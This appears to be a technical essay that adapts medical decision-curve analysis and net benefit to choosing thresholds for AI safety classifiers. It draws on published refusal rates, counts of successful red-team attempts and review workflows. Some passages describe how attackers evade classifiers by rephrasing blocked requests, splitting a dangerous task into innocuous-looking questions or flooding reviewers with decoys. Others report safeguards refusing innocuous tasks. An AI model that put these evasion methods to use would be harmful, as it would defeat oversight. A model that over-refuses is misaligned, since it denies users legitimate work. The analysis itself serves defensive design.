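The Norwegian model's extreme predictions are typical of overfitting to chance patterns in the data. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this in the 2008 paper with 500 patients, 10% of whom have a disease, and 20 predictors that are random numbers. A model built from these numbers typically has an AUC of about 0.70 on the same patients, but on new patients its AUC would be 0.50, no better than chance. On new patients, an overfitted model tends to make high risks too high and low risks too low, so it can do worse than one default at some thresholds and worse than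 the other default at others.

Cross-validation corrects for this by testing the model only on patients it was not built on. The procedure that Vickers and colleagues recommend has five steps:

1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups with equal numbers of cases.
2. Build the model on nine groups and use it to predict the risks in the tenth.
3. Repeat this for each group, so that every patient has a prediction from a model built without that patient.
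4. Calculate net benefit from these predictions at each threshold.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 200 times with new random groups, and average the results.

They tested cross-validation on data from 740 men who had a prostate biopsy. At a threshold of 25%, a model with four predictors had a net benefit of 11.7% in the full data. When they rebuilt the model on random samples of 77 men, 20 of them with cancer, its average net benefit in those same samples was 13.0%, which was too optimistic. Cross-validation lowered this to 11.0%. With 100 cancers in the sample, the average was 12.2% before cross-validation and 11.7% after. They saw little need for a correction when a study has more than 20 cases per predictor.

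Vickers and colleagues count the difference between 11.0% and 11.7% as bias, but some of it may be real. A model built on 77 men will usually predict worse than one built on 740, and cross-validation is supposed to detect that.

Cross-validation does not show how the model will perform in another hospital. All ten groups come from the same place, so the average predicted risk will match the event rate even if it would be far too high elsewhere. Cross-validating within the Norwegian data could have shown that the predictions were too extreme, but not that benign tissue would be half as common in Indiana.

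### Whether net benefit needs a confidence interval

Even with perfect calibration, a net benefit calculated from 100 men depends partly on chance. Statisticians disagree about how to handle this uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues argue in the 2019 guide that the rational choice among reasonable options is usually the one with the highest expected utility, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. They suggest that someone rushing home should take the bus route with the shorter average time, even if the difference could be due to chance. They would use confidence intervals mainly to decide whether more research is needed. Hoessly recommends adding confidence bands to decision curves, because a model may fall below a default strategy by chance. Some statisticians have also proposed significance tests.

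The blood marker shows what is at stake. The table compares it with biopsying everyone, using a normal approximation for the effect of chance.

| Threshold | Marker's lead in net benefit (points) | 95% confidence interval with 100 men | Men needed for the interval to exclude zero | Chance that biopsying everyone is really better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.4 | −3.2 to 4.1 | About 8,000 | 41% |
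| 15% | 1.4 | −2.4 to 5.2 | About 725 | 23% |
| 20% | 3.25 | −0.9 to 7.4 | About 165 | 6% |

The fourth column assumes that a larger study would find the same proportions, and the last column assumes that nothing else is known about the marker. At a threshold of 20%, a urologist who insisted on statistical significance would keep biopsying everyone, even though the marker is very probably better. Biopsying everyone is also a decision, and nobody has shown that it is significantly better than using the marker.

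The same figures can show how much a further study would be worth. A urologist with a threshold of 12% currently has a 41% chance of choosing the wrong strategy, so a perfect study that revealed the better one would bring an expected gain equivalent to detecting almost six more cancers per 1,000 men. At a threshold of 20%, the expected gain would be about 0.6. A significance test gives "not significant" at both thresholds, so it doesn't show this tenfold difference in the value of more data.

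The case for intervals is stronger when a model would replace an established practice. Vickers and colleagues accepted in 2008 that doctors may then reasonably want to be sure the model is unlikely to make outcomes worse. They proposed reporting an interval for the difference between two strategies at a few important thresholds. To calculate it, an analyst draws at least 1,000 random samples from the data, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the difference each time. In their prostate data, using the model instead of biopsying everyone gained 3.0 percentage points at a threshold of 15%, with an interval of 1.7 to 4.9.

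An interval for the difference in net benefit between two strategies is more useful than separate bands around each curve. A sample that happens to include many cancers raises the net benefit of both the model and biopsying everyone, so their bands can overlap widely even when one strategy is better in almost every sample.

The argument for choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility is convincing, but the highest line on a graph may not belong to that strategy. The model built from 20 random numbers would probably beat both defaults at some thresholds in its own data, but there would be no reason to expect it to do so in new data. A small study of an implausible marker deserves similar caution. Confidence intervals offer only limited protection, because they measure chance variation among patients like those in the study. Surgeons in Indiana could not have learned from a narrow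 interval in Norwegian data that the model's probabilities were wrong for their own patients.

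## Setting thresholds for an AI safety classifier

A company that runs a safety classifier must choose the score at which it intervenes. That choice implies a cost ratio, as a urologist's cut-off for a biopsy does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published refusal rates for several of its classifiers and explained why it accepts many false alarms. Those papers and announcements give no cost ratio, so readers can only guess how much worse Anthropic considers a missed harmful request than a harmless one blocked by mistake.

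### Starting from a refusal rate

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained to stop people obtaining detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Written rules, called a constitution, set out which content is harmful and which is harmless. To be deployed, the classifiers had to have a low false-positive rate and use an acceptable amount of computation. An early version was hard to get past but refused far more requests than later ones. An improved version refused more than 95% of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

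In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose a refusal rate first, then set the cut-offs for most of their classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with a chatbot. They then offered testers rewards for getting past the safeguards and counted the serious weaknesses the testers found.

| System | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
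|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads each answer together with the request | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Production version, which also uses the model's internal signals | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The first two systems had the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but on real traffic one refused almost twice as many requests as the other. A rate fixed on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many users a classifier will inconvenience. A refusal rate also includes both harmless requests and harmful ones that the classifier was right to refuse.

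Cunningham and colleagues consider the production version the best trade-off. It refuses 14 more requests per 100,000 than the older system above it in the table, but has a lower rate of serious weaknesses. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the older system. At the older system's rate, we would expect 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Nobody could calculate net benefit from these figures either, because they count weaknesses found by paid testers, not harmful requests missed in real traffic.

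### Safety margins

When Anthropic launched the more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than ideal.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin in which the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which amounts to setting a lower threshold for flagging a request.

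Even if the company published the cut-off, an analyst could not infer a cost ratio from it, because the margin also protects against people who get slightly past the classifier. They should reach only requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to be dangerous. The width of the margin therefore depends on both how bad the company thinks a miss is and how much it trusts the classifier. Doctors' choices similarly reflect both their values and their beliefs about risk.

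In July Anthropic explained which cybersecurity requests it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing an organisation's defences by breaking in | Block until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
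| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

These categories combine the chance that someone will misuse an answer with the damage that misuse would do. Using a threshold separates the two, which helps explain why the company lifts some safeguards for vetted organisations. A request to test a hospital's defences is less likely to be an attack if it comes from the hospital's own security team than if it comes from a stranger. The team's request can therefore fall below a threshold that the stranger's would exceed, even if a missed attack matters just as much in both cases.

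The July post also proposes a severity scale for techniques that get past safeguards, running from None through Low, Medium and High to Critical. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. The scale doesn't compare harms with false alarms, but someone who already has a cost ratio for one level could use it to estimate ratios for the others. If each step meant five times the harm, a person who would accept 19 false alarms to stop one Low case should accept 19 × 5³, or 2,375, to stop a Critical one.

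Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which is close to the default strategy of intervening for everyone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An August update cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Whether the update was a net gain depends on how many more harmful requests now get through, which the company does not report. If the update unblocked 17,000 harmless requests, someone who considers allowing one harmful request as bad as blocking 1,000 harmless ones should favor it only if it let through fewer than 17 additional harmful requests.

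Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model has greater cyber capabilities. Its system card, the safety document published with a model, reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch but more frequent blocking than for Anthropic's Opus 5.

As a rough calculation, suppose that one request or session in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier catches all of them. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of requests then makes four false flags for each harmful request it stops, and one that fires in 5% of sessions makes 499 for each harmful session. The first is better than no classifier if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false flag, and the second only if a miss is more than 499 times as bad. The published rates are not directly comparable, since one counts requests and the other sessions, and they cover different subjects. A real comparison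 would also need the true share of harmful traffic, which neither source gives.

None of these documents reports asking anyone for a threshold. A search of preprints for decision curves for safety classifiers returned only medical studies and papers on general methods. Companies may have done such work privately, and a wider search might find a published example.

### Penalties for wrong answers

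Researchers do state thresholds openly in work on whether a language model should answer a question when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when they are unsure because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A right answer would still score 1 and "I don't know" would still score 0, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t).

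If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

The average score over N questions is

right answers/N − wrong answers/N × t/(1 − t)

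which is the formula for net benefit, with right answers as true positives and wrong answers as false positives. The same rule could score a safety classifier. It would earn 1 for each harmful request it blocked, lose pt/(1 − pt) for each harmless one, and score nothing for requests it let through. At a threshold of 5%, the penalty would be about 0.05.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept arbitrary or even random thresholds, provided the test's instructions state them. That is reasonable for a general test of many models. But a company deciding when to block requests has a particular application and particular users, so the objection is much weaker, and the company could not justify a random threshold.

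Developers can also build a threshold into a model during training. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty gives only one threshold. One earlier method used a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, and another trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper proposes a way to train a single model that can follow different targets. A safety classifier needs similar flexibility, because a company may want to review a request at a probability too low to justify blocking it.

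### Two classifiers and a million requests

A hypothetical example shows how a threshold can decide between two classifiers. An AI service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Classifier A flags 90 of the harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. Classifier B flags 97 of the harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones. The company would have staff review at most 200 similar requests to find one harmful request, so its threshold for review is 0.5% and its cost ratio is 199 to 1. Per million requests, the net benefits are

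A: 90 − 5,000/199 = 64.9

B: 97 − 20,000/199 = −3.5

Using A is as good as finding about 65 harmful requests without reviewing any harmless ones. Using B is slightly worse than reviewing nothing, even though it misses only three harmful requests. Hoessly's comparison of event rates with the threshold leads to the same conclusion. About 1.8% of the requests that A flags are harmful, well above the 0.5% threshold, but only 0.48% of those that B flags are.

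Now suppose the company wants to block flagged requests, and would block at most 19 harmless requests to stop one harmful one. The threshold is then 1 in 20, or 5%. A's net benefit falls to −173 and B's to −956, so the company would do better to block nothing than to use either classifier at its present cut-off.

B catches seven more harmful requests than A and makes 15,000 more false flags. B is therefore better only if one miss is worse than about 2,143 false flags (15,000/7).

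| Number of false flags that one miss outweighs | Threshold | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 56 | Above 1.8% | Flag nothing |
| 56 to 2,143 | 0.047% to 1.8% | Use A |
| 2,143 to about 327,000 | 0.0003% to 0.047% | Use B |
| More than about 327,000 | Below 0.0003% | Flag everything |

A developer could make this choice using one of the usual summary measures, without asking anyone how bad each error is. Flagging nothing has the highest accuracy, 99.99%, because the cases that should be flagged are so rare. Never forecasting a tornado was more accurate than Finley's forecasts for the same reason. B has the higher Youden index, 0.95 against about 0.90, so a developer who relied on that index would choose B. At this prevalence, that means counting a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false flag.

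The crossing point of 2,143 depends on only seven extra harmful requests that B caught and A missed. If B had caught 94 harmful requests instead of 97, the crossing point would be 3,750. Counting the harmful requests a classifier misses is also much harder than counting missed cancers, because a medical study can biopsy every man. About one in 100,000 of the requests that A lets through is harmful, so staff would have to read nearly a million to find the ten it missed. This may be why developers report how often paid testers get past a classifier, which is easier to count.

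The calculation also assumes that the company can review everything a classifier flags. If its staff had time to review only 5,090 requests, the number A flags, the company would have to raise B's cut-off until B also flagged 5,090. Flores and colleagues show that when the number of flags is fixed, ranking classifiers by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by the share of their flags that are correct. The company could therefore choose between A and B without a cost ratio, but it would still need one to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

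### Reviewing, blocking or using a weaker model

The 5% threshold comes from comparing blocking a request with letting it through. If the company can also review requests, it should block a request without review only when that is better than reviewing it. Suppose, again hypothetically, that reviewers recognise 90% of harmful requests and never stop a harmless one. If stopping a harmful request has a value of 1, blocking a harmless request has a value of −1/19, or −0.053, and reviewing a harmless request has a value of −0.9/199, or −0.0045.

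Compared with review, blocking at once gains 0.1 for each harmful request, because reviewers would miss a tenth of them, and loses about 0.048 for each harmless one. The threshold for blocking at once is therefore 0.048/(0.048 + 0.1), or about 32%. The company should let requests through when the probability of harm is below 0.5%, review them between 0.5% and 32%, and block them above 32%. Review plays the same role as the scan a doctor orders for a woman with an intermediate risk of ovarian cancer.

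A person asking a chatbot a question will not wait an hour for a reviewer. If the review happens after the model has answered, the company can still close an attacker's account, but it can't take back the answer. Finding the request then does less good, so the threshold for review should be higher than if reviewers could intervene in time.

A second classifier can act as a faster reviewer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' production system passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more computationally intensive classifier, and the system refused 0.05%, or about one request for every 110 passed on. The first stage can have a low threshold because a false flag there uses only a little extra computing time. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for sensitive topics such as biology, while theirs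 screens for attempts to get round the safeguards.

A company can also make blocking less harmful to harmless users. When Fable 5's classifiers fired, a less capable model answered instead, which Anthropic considers a far better experience than a refusal. Suppose this is a quarter as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. If the weaker model gives an attacker no useful help, the cost ratio rises from 19 to 1 to 76 to 1, and the threshold falls from 5% to 1.3%. Classifier A would then have a net benefit of 24 per million instead of −173. But if the weaker model gave the attacker half as much help as Fable 5, the ratio would be only 38 to 1, and A would again be worse than no classifier.

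### When a score is not a probability

These thresholds apply to the probability that a real request is harmful, which may be very different from a classifier's score. Developers often test classifiers on sets in which harmful requests are common. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful, and it gives a request a score of 90%. If only 100 in a million real requests are harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.09%, well below a review threshold of 0.5%.

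The same correction can convert a probability threshold into a score cut-off. To review requests with at least a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the company should set the cut-off at a score of about 98%. To block requests with at least a 5% chance, it should set the cut-off at about 99.8%. If the company applied the 0.5% threshold directly to the scores, it would treat a missed harmful request as about two million times as bad as a needless review.

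Many classifiers' scores are least informative at this end of the scale. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open classifiers built on language models, using 12 sets of requests and answers. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, but were right less often than that. Liu and colleagues grouped verdicts by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 14.4 percentage points for the best classifier of requests and 11.4 points for the best classifier of answers. These classifiers are now at least two years old, and newer ones may do better.

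With an average gap of 14 points, a classifier could not distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 5% risk. Even an average gap of one point could include large errors near such low thresholds, because most requests score far from them. The gap for WildGuard, the best classifier for requests, ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points across the test sets, so a correction that works on one set may fail on another.

A company with enough labelled traffic doesn't have to treat the scores as probabilities. It could sort real requests by score, have staff label a sample in each score band, and put the cut-off where about one request in 200 is harmful. If staff labelled 4,000 requests near the cut-off, they should find about 20 harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share would run from about 0.3% to 0.8%, or about 320 to 130 false flags per harmful request, which is precise enough to distinguish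 a threshold for review from one for blocking.

But a cut-off chosen this way can go out of date quickly, because attackers change their requests to get lower scores. WildGuard still classified most requests correctly on a set designed to get round safeguards, but its average calibration gap was 34.9 points. Medical models can also lose calibration when a hospital's patients change, but that change isn't a deliberate attempt to avoid detection.

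### Who could take the urologist's place

Urologists perform biopsies, see the complications, and treat the men whose cancers they find late. No one sees a safety classifier's errors as completely.

| Respondent | What they know | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Policy staff at the company | Traffic, past misuse, review costs and the law | The company's revenue and reputation, and their own jobs |
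| Experts in biology or cybersecurity | What an answer would enable someone to do, and where else they could learn it | Their own work, if the classifier blocks it |
| Users | What a blocked request costs them | Time and lost work, and little of the harm from most misses |
| People exposed to the harm | What an attack would mean for their lives | Their health, safety or money, often without using the service |

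Policy staff are the easiest people to ask, and someone in their position has to make the final decision. Their answers may include harms to the company that matter much less to anyone else. Fear of a scandal after a missed attack would lower their threshold, as fear of a lawsuit lowers a doctor's, while fear of losing paying customers over too many refusals would raise it. An analyst should ask them for one cost ratio for the public and another for the company, and ask them to explain any difference.

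Experts can best judge how much damage a missed request would do. The benefit of blocking depends on what an attacker could achieve without the answer. For example, in June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, so an independent expert's judgement would be more credible. If Anthropic is right, blocking Fable 5's answers would deny an attacker very little, and only a high threshold would be justified. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

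Before updating its biology classifier, Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on the rules for what to block. It does not report asking them how many harmless questions they would block to stop one dangerous one. A virologist could answer that, but the classifier may also interrupt her own work. She could reasonably judge what an attacker would gain from a model's answer and let others decide how much the interruptions matter.

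Users know most about false positives. SC Media reported that security professionals complained soon after Fable 5's launch. One of them, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, wrote that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Users can tell an analyst whether a blocked request delays them by ten seconds or an afternoon. But they can't see the attacks that the classifier stopped, and those who complain in public may have lost more than most users.

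Respondents' answers also depend on the alternative they have in mind. A user who compares Fable 5's safeguards with no safeguards will notice only the interruptions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that this is the wrong comparison, because the company would not have released the model without safeguards. On this view, users who got a weaker model 5% of the time would otherwise have got it 100% of the time. The equivalent in the hypothetical example is to compare a classifier with flagging everything. Classifier B would let through almost 980,000 harmless requests and three harmful ones, which is an improvement for anyone who considers missing a harmful request less than about 327,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. An analyst should therefore tell respondents whether the company would otherwise release the model without safeguards or not release it at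 all.

People exposed to the harm have the strongest claim to say how bad a miss would be. They might be patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker could shut down, or residents of a city where someone could release a toxin. Most have never seen the classifier's error rates, and asking them about one request in a million could produce answers as insensitive to risk as those in the English survey of cancer testing. They also lose something if a classifier blocks harmless medical research, but are unlikely to think of this unless the question mentions it.

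It therefore seems better to divide the question among several groups than to ask any one group for a threshold. Experts can estimate how often a missed request would lead to harm and how serious that harm would be. Users can describe how a false flag affects them. A sample of the public can then compare the two kinds of loss, described by their effects on people, and policy staff can calculate the resulting threshold and explain any departure from it. The tuberculosis surveys support this division, since doctors there estimated the individual risks fairly well but combined them badly. The answers would need the same credibility checks as a doctor's. The ratio between the two losses would apply only to the kind of harm the respondents had considered, so a ratio chosen for stolen passwords would be far too low for help with a biological weapon.

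## Thresholds for rare and catastrophic harms

Suppose everyone a company consults considers helping with a biological attack 100,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless question. The threshold is then about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, a risk that is hard to picture and even harder to check. The same formula gives the threshold for a biopsy, but a urologist has seen enough patients to picture a 10% risk, and a hospital can check whether a model's 10% estimates are accurate.

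### Tiny probabilities and large numbers of victims

Some people treat a small probability as zero. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) describes a laboratory experiment in which many participants bid nothing for insurance, apparently because a loss seemed too unlikely to worry about. Others give small probabilities too much weight, which *Exaggerated Risk* presents as the usual pattern in choices between gambles. Sunstein and Zeckhauser discuss probability neglect, in which people focus on a frightening outcome and pay less attention to how likely it is. This can put them in more danger, for instance if they drive instead of flying.

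These mistakes would distort an elicited threshold. Suppose two people would both settle on a cost ratio of 100,000 to 1 after careful thought. An interviewer asks each of them whether to block requests with a given chance of leading to an attack, and lowers the chance until they say no. The first person rounds anything below 0.1% down to zero, so his answers imply a ratio of 999 to 1. The second thinks only about the attack and would still block requests with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to one. In the earlier example with two classifiers, the company would use classifier A if it relied on the first person's answers, and would flag every request if it relied on the second's.

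People also have trouble weighing large numbers of victims. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Respondents seem to have judged by the share of people saved, which made each life in the larger group count for about an eleventh as much. Someone who reasons this way may give similar cost ratios for an attack that kills half a village and one that kills half a city.

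Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, found that people needed fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. They gave people the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant, along with comparisons such as deaths in car accidents. They recommend using comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale, so that people can draw on their own sense of each risk.

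Giving people comparisons can also change their answers greatly. When researchers running a forecasting tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. They later gave people from the same sample ten reference points, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about whether the switch from percentages to odds or the list of unlikely events had more effect.

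Neither figure is a very reliable measure of what the public believes. An interviewer should use both formats, choose reference points well above and well below the plausible range, and report any gap between the answers. It may be better still to avoid tiny probabilities. The analyst could ask respondents how many harmless requests they would block to prevent one death, then multiply by the number of deaths expected from an attack. If they say 1,000 and an attack would kill 100 people, the ratio is 100,000 to 1. This assumes that 100 deaths are 100 times as bad as one, so the analyst should show respondents the result and ask whether they accept it.

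### What 30,000 uneventful cases can prove

A company that lets low-scoring requests through needs evidence that the share of harmful ones among them is below its threshold. Suppose its staff read 30,000 such requests and find nothing harmful. If r is the true rate and n the number of independent cases, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

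e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

For 30,000 cases, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be 1 in 20,000 or 1 in a billion. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 is a tenth of the bound, so the company cannot yet justify letting these requests through.

The table shows how much data other thresholds require. The last column is for checking calibration, which takes more data than establishing an upper bound. That column uses the same target of about 20 harmful requests as the earlier example of labelling traffic near a cut-off.

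| Threshold | Cost ratio | Cases needed if none is harmful | Cases needed to find about 20 harmful ones at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 to 1 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 to 1 | 300,000 | 2 million |
| 0.0001% | 999,999 to 1 | 3 million | 20 million |

The cases in the last column must all have scores close to the cut-off, so the company would have to collect far more traffic than the number of cases shown. Even a large evaluation can be too small. About 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' production system revealed one serious weakness, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 42,000 on the rate per attempt. That bound applies only to similar attempts.

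Labelling errors also become a serious problem. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, they will make about 2,000 such mistakes in a sample of 2 million requests, of which only 20 are actually harmful. Someone would have to recheck every positive label.

The company can reduce the amount of data it needs by separating the chance that a request seeks help with a weapon from the chance that answering such a request would lead to an attack. Reviewers can recognise these requests, but they cannot tell whether an answer would have led to an attack, so experts have to estimate the second chance. Suppose they put it at one in 1,000. A 0.001% chance of an attack then corresponds to a 1% chance that the request seeks help with a weapon, and a few thousand labelled cases are enough to check a 1% threshold. But any error in the experts' estimate changes the correct threshold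 by the same factor. If the true figure is one in 100, the threshold should be 0.1%, and if it is one in 10,000, the threshold should be 10%.

### Several harms of different severity

A single request may carry a small chance of catastrophe and a larger chance of something minor. One cost ratio cannot describe both. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of different harms, only one of which can occur, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be the benefits of preventing them. If p₀ is the probability of no harm and H is the cost of a false alarm, the company should act if

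p₁ × B₁ + p₂ × B₂ + … > p₀ × H

With only one kind of harm, this is the urologist's rule.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. A request has a 2% chance of leading to a minor harm, and preventing it has a benefit of 5 units. The same request has a 0.001% chance of leading to a catastrophic harm, and preventing that has a benefit of 100,000 units.

Minor harm: 0.02 × 5 = 0.1

Catastrophic harm: 0.00001 × 100,000 = 1.0

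The total of 1.1 exceeds the expected loss from a false alarm, 0.98, so the company should act. If the probability of catastrophe were half as large, the total would be 0.6, and the company should let the request through.

A classifier with a single score for "any harm" would give the request a probability of 2.001% in one case and 2.0005% in the other. No cut-off on that score could reliably separate the two cases. The company therefore needs a separate probability for each level of severity, or at least a separate classifier for catastrophic harm.

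Net benefit needs the same change. To calculate it in units of false alarms, we multiply the number of true positives of each kind by the benefit of catching one, add the results, subtract the number of false positives multiplied by H, and divide by the number of requests. In a million requests with the original probabilities, about 20,000 would lead to minor harm and ten to catastrophe. Suppose classifier C catches 19,000 of the minor cases and five of the catastrophic ones, while D catches 10,000 and nine. C detects 95% of all harmful requests and D only 50%, but if they raise the same number of false alarms, D is much better because it prevents harm worth 950,000, compared with 595,000 for C.

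The result depends heavily on the figure of 100,000, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation, but the company may not need to settle on an exact value. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.001%, acting is right whenever the catastrophe is more than about 88,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Respondents can say whether they think it is, as Nixon and colleagues ask a doctor to do. The company still has to estimate the probability, and an error there affects the result as much as an error in the ratio of harms.

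False alarms can also have rare, serious consequences. If one in 100,000 of them blocked research that would have prevented an equally bad catastrophe, the average harm from a false alarm would rise from 1 to 2. The request with a total of 1.1 should then go through. An analyst who gives a large weight to rare harms from one type of error should at least consider rare harms from the other.

### Attackers and linked failures

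Unlike a tumour, an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If a classifier catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it will miss at least one in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The relevant sensitivity is therefore the chance of stopping the attacker before any attempt succeeds, so closing an account after several blocked requests may help more than slightly improving the classifier.

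An attacker can also split a dangerous task into questions that look harmless. In the example above, a question that adds 0.0001% to the chance of catastrophe has an expected harm of 0.1, far less than the harm of a false alarm. Twenty such questions together have an expected harm of 2. A company that applied its threshold to each question separately would answer all twenty, even though it should stop the conversation if stopping it would do less harm than that.

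Attackers share methods, so their attempts are often not independent, which weakens the bound of 3/n. Suppose 30 testers make 1,000 attempts each, and every tester either knows a method that works or does not. If nobody succeeds, the 30,000 attempts provide little more information than 30 would. The upper bound on the share of testers who know a working method is then about 10%, and it does not cover methods that none of them had thought of.

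Linked failures also matter because net benefit is an average. Suppose one classifier misses ten harmful requests every year, and another misses none for nine years and then 100 in the tenth, when a new method spreads. Their average net benefit is the same. But the second classifier would be worse if 100 simultaneous attacks would overwhelm hospitals or emergency services, because they would then do more than ten times as much harm as ten attacks. The company could treat a wave of attacks as a separate, more severe harm in the rule, but it would need to estimate how likely one is.

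Unlike a missed cancer, a harmful request that the classifier misses may lead to harm years later in another country, and investigators may never connect that harm with the model. A year with no known harm is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is right.

### When reviewers cannot read everything

Low thresholds can flag far more requests than staff can review. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 5% of them score above its review threshold. At three minutes each, those 50,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, while twenty reviewers working eight hours each can complete only 3,200 reviews. Singh and colleagues call the benefit that remains under such a limit the realised net benefit, and it could be a small part of the net benefit shown on the decision curve.

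The reviewers should start with the requests where they can prevent the most expected harm, which may not be the ones most likely to be harmful. A request with a 2% chance of the minor harm scores 0.1 on that measure. One with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe scores 1.0, so they should review it first, even though it is 2,000 times less likely to be harmful.

The company also has to decide what happens to the other 46,800 requests. If it lets them all through, its real threshold is the risk of the last request the reviewers reach. If it blocks them all, it refuses many harmless users because it has too few reviewers. It would do better to apply the rule for blocking to each request. Attackers can also exploit the shortage, since 10,000 decoy requests would keep these reviewers busy for three days.

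### Asking experts how likely a catastrophe is

Analysts have no record of catastrophes to count, so they have to rely partly on judgement for the probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

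On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average was 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), falling to 12% in a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

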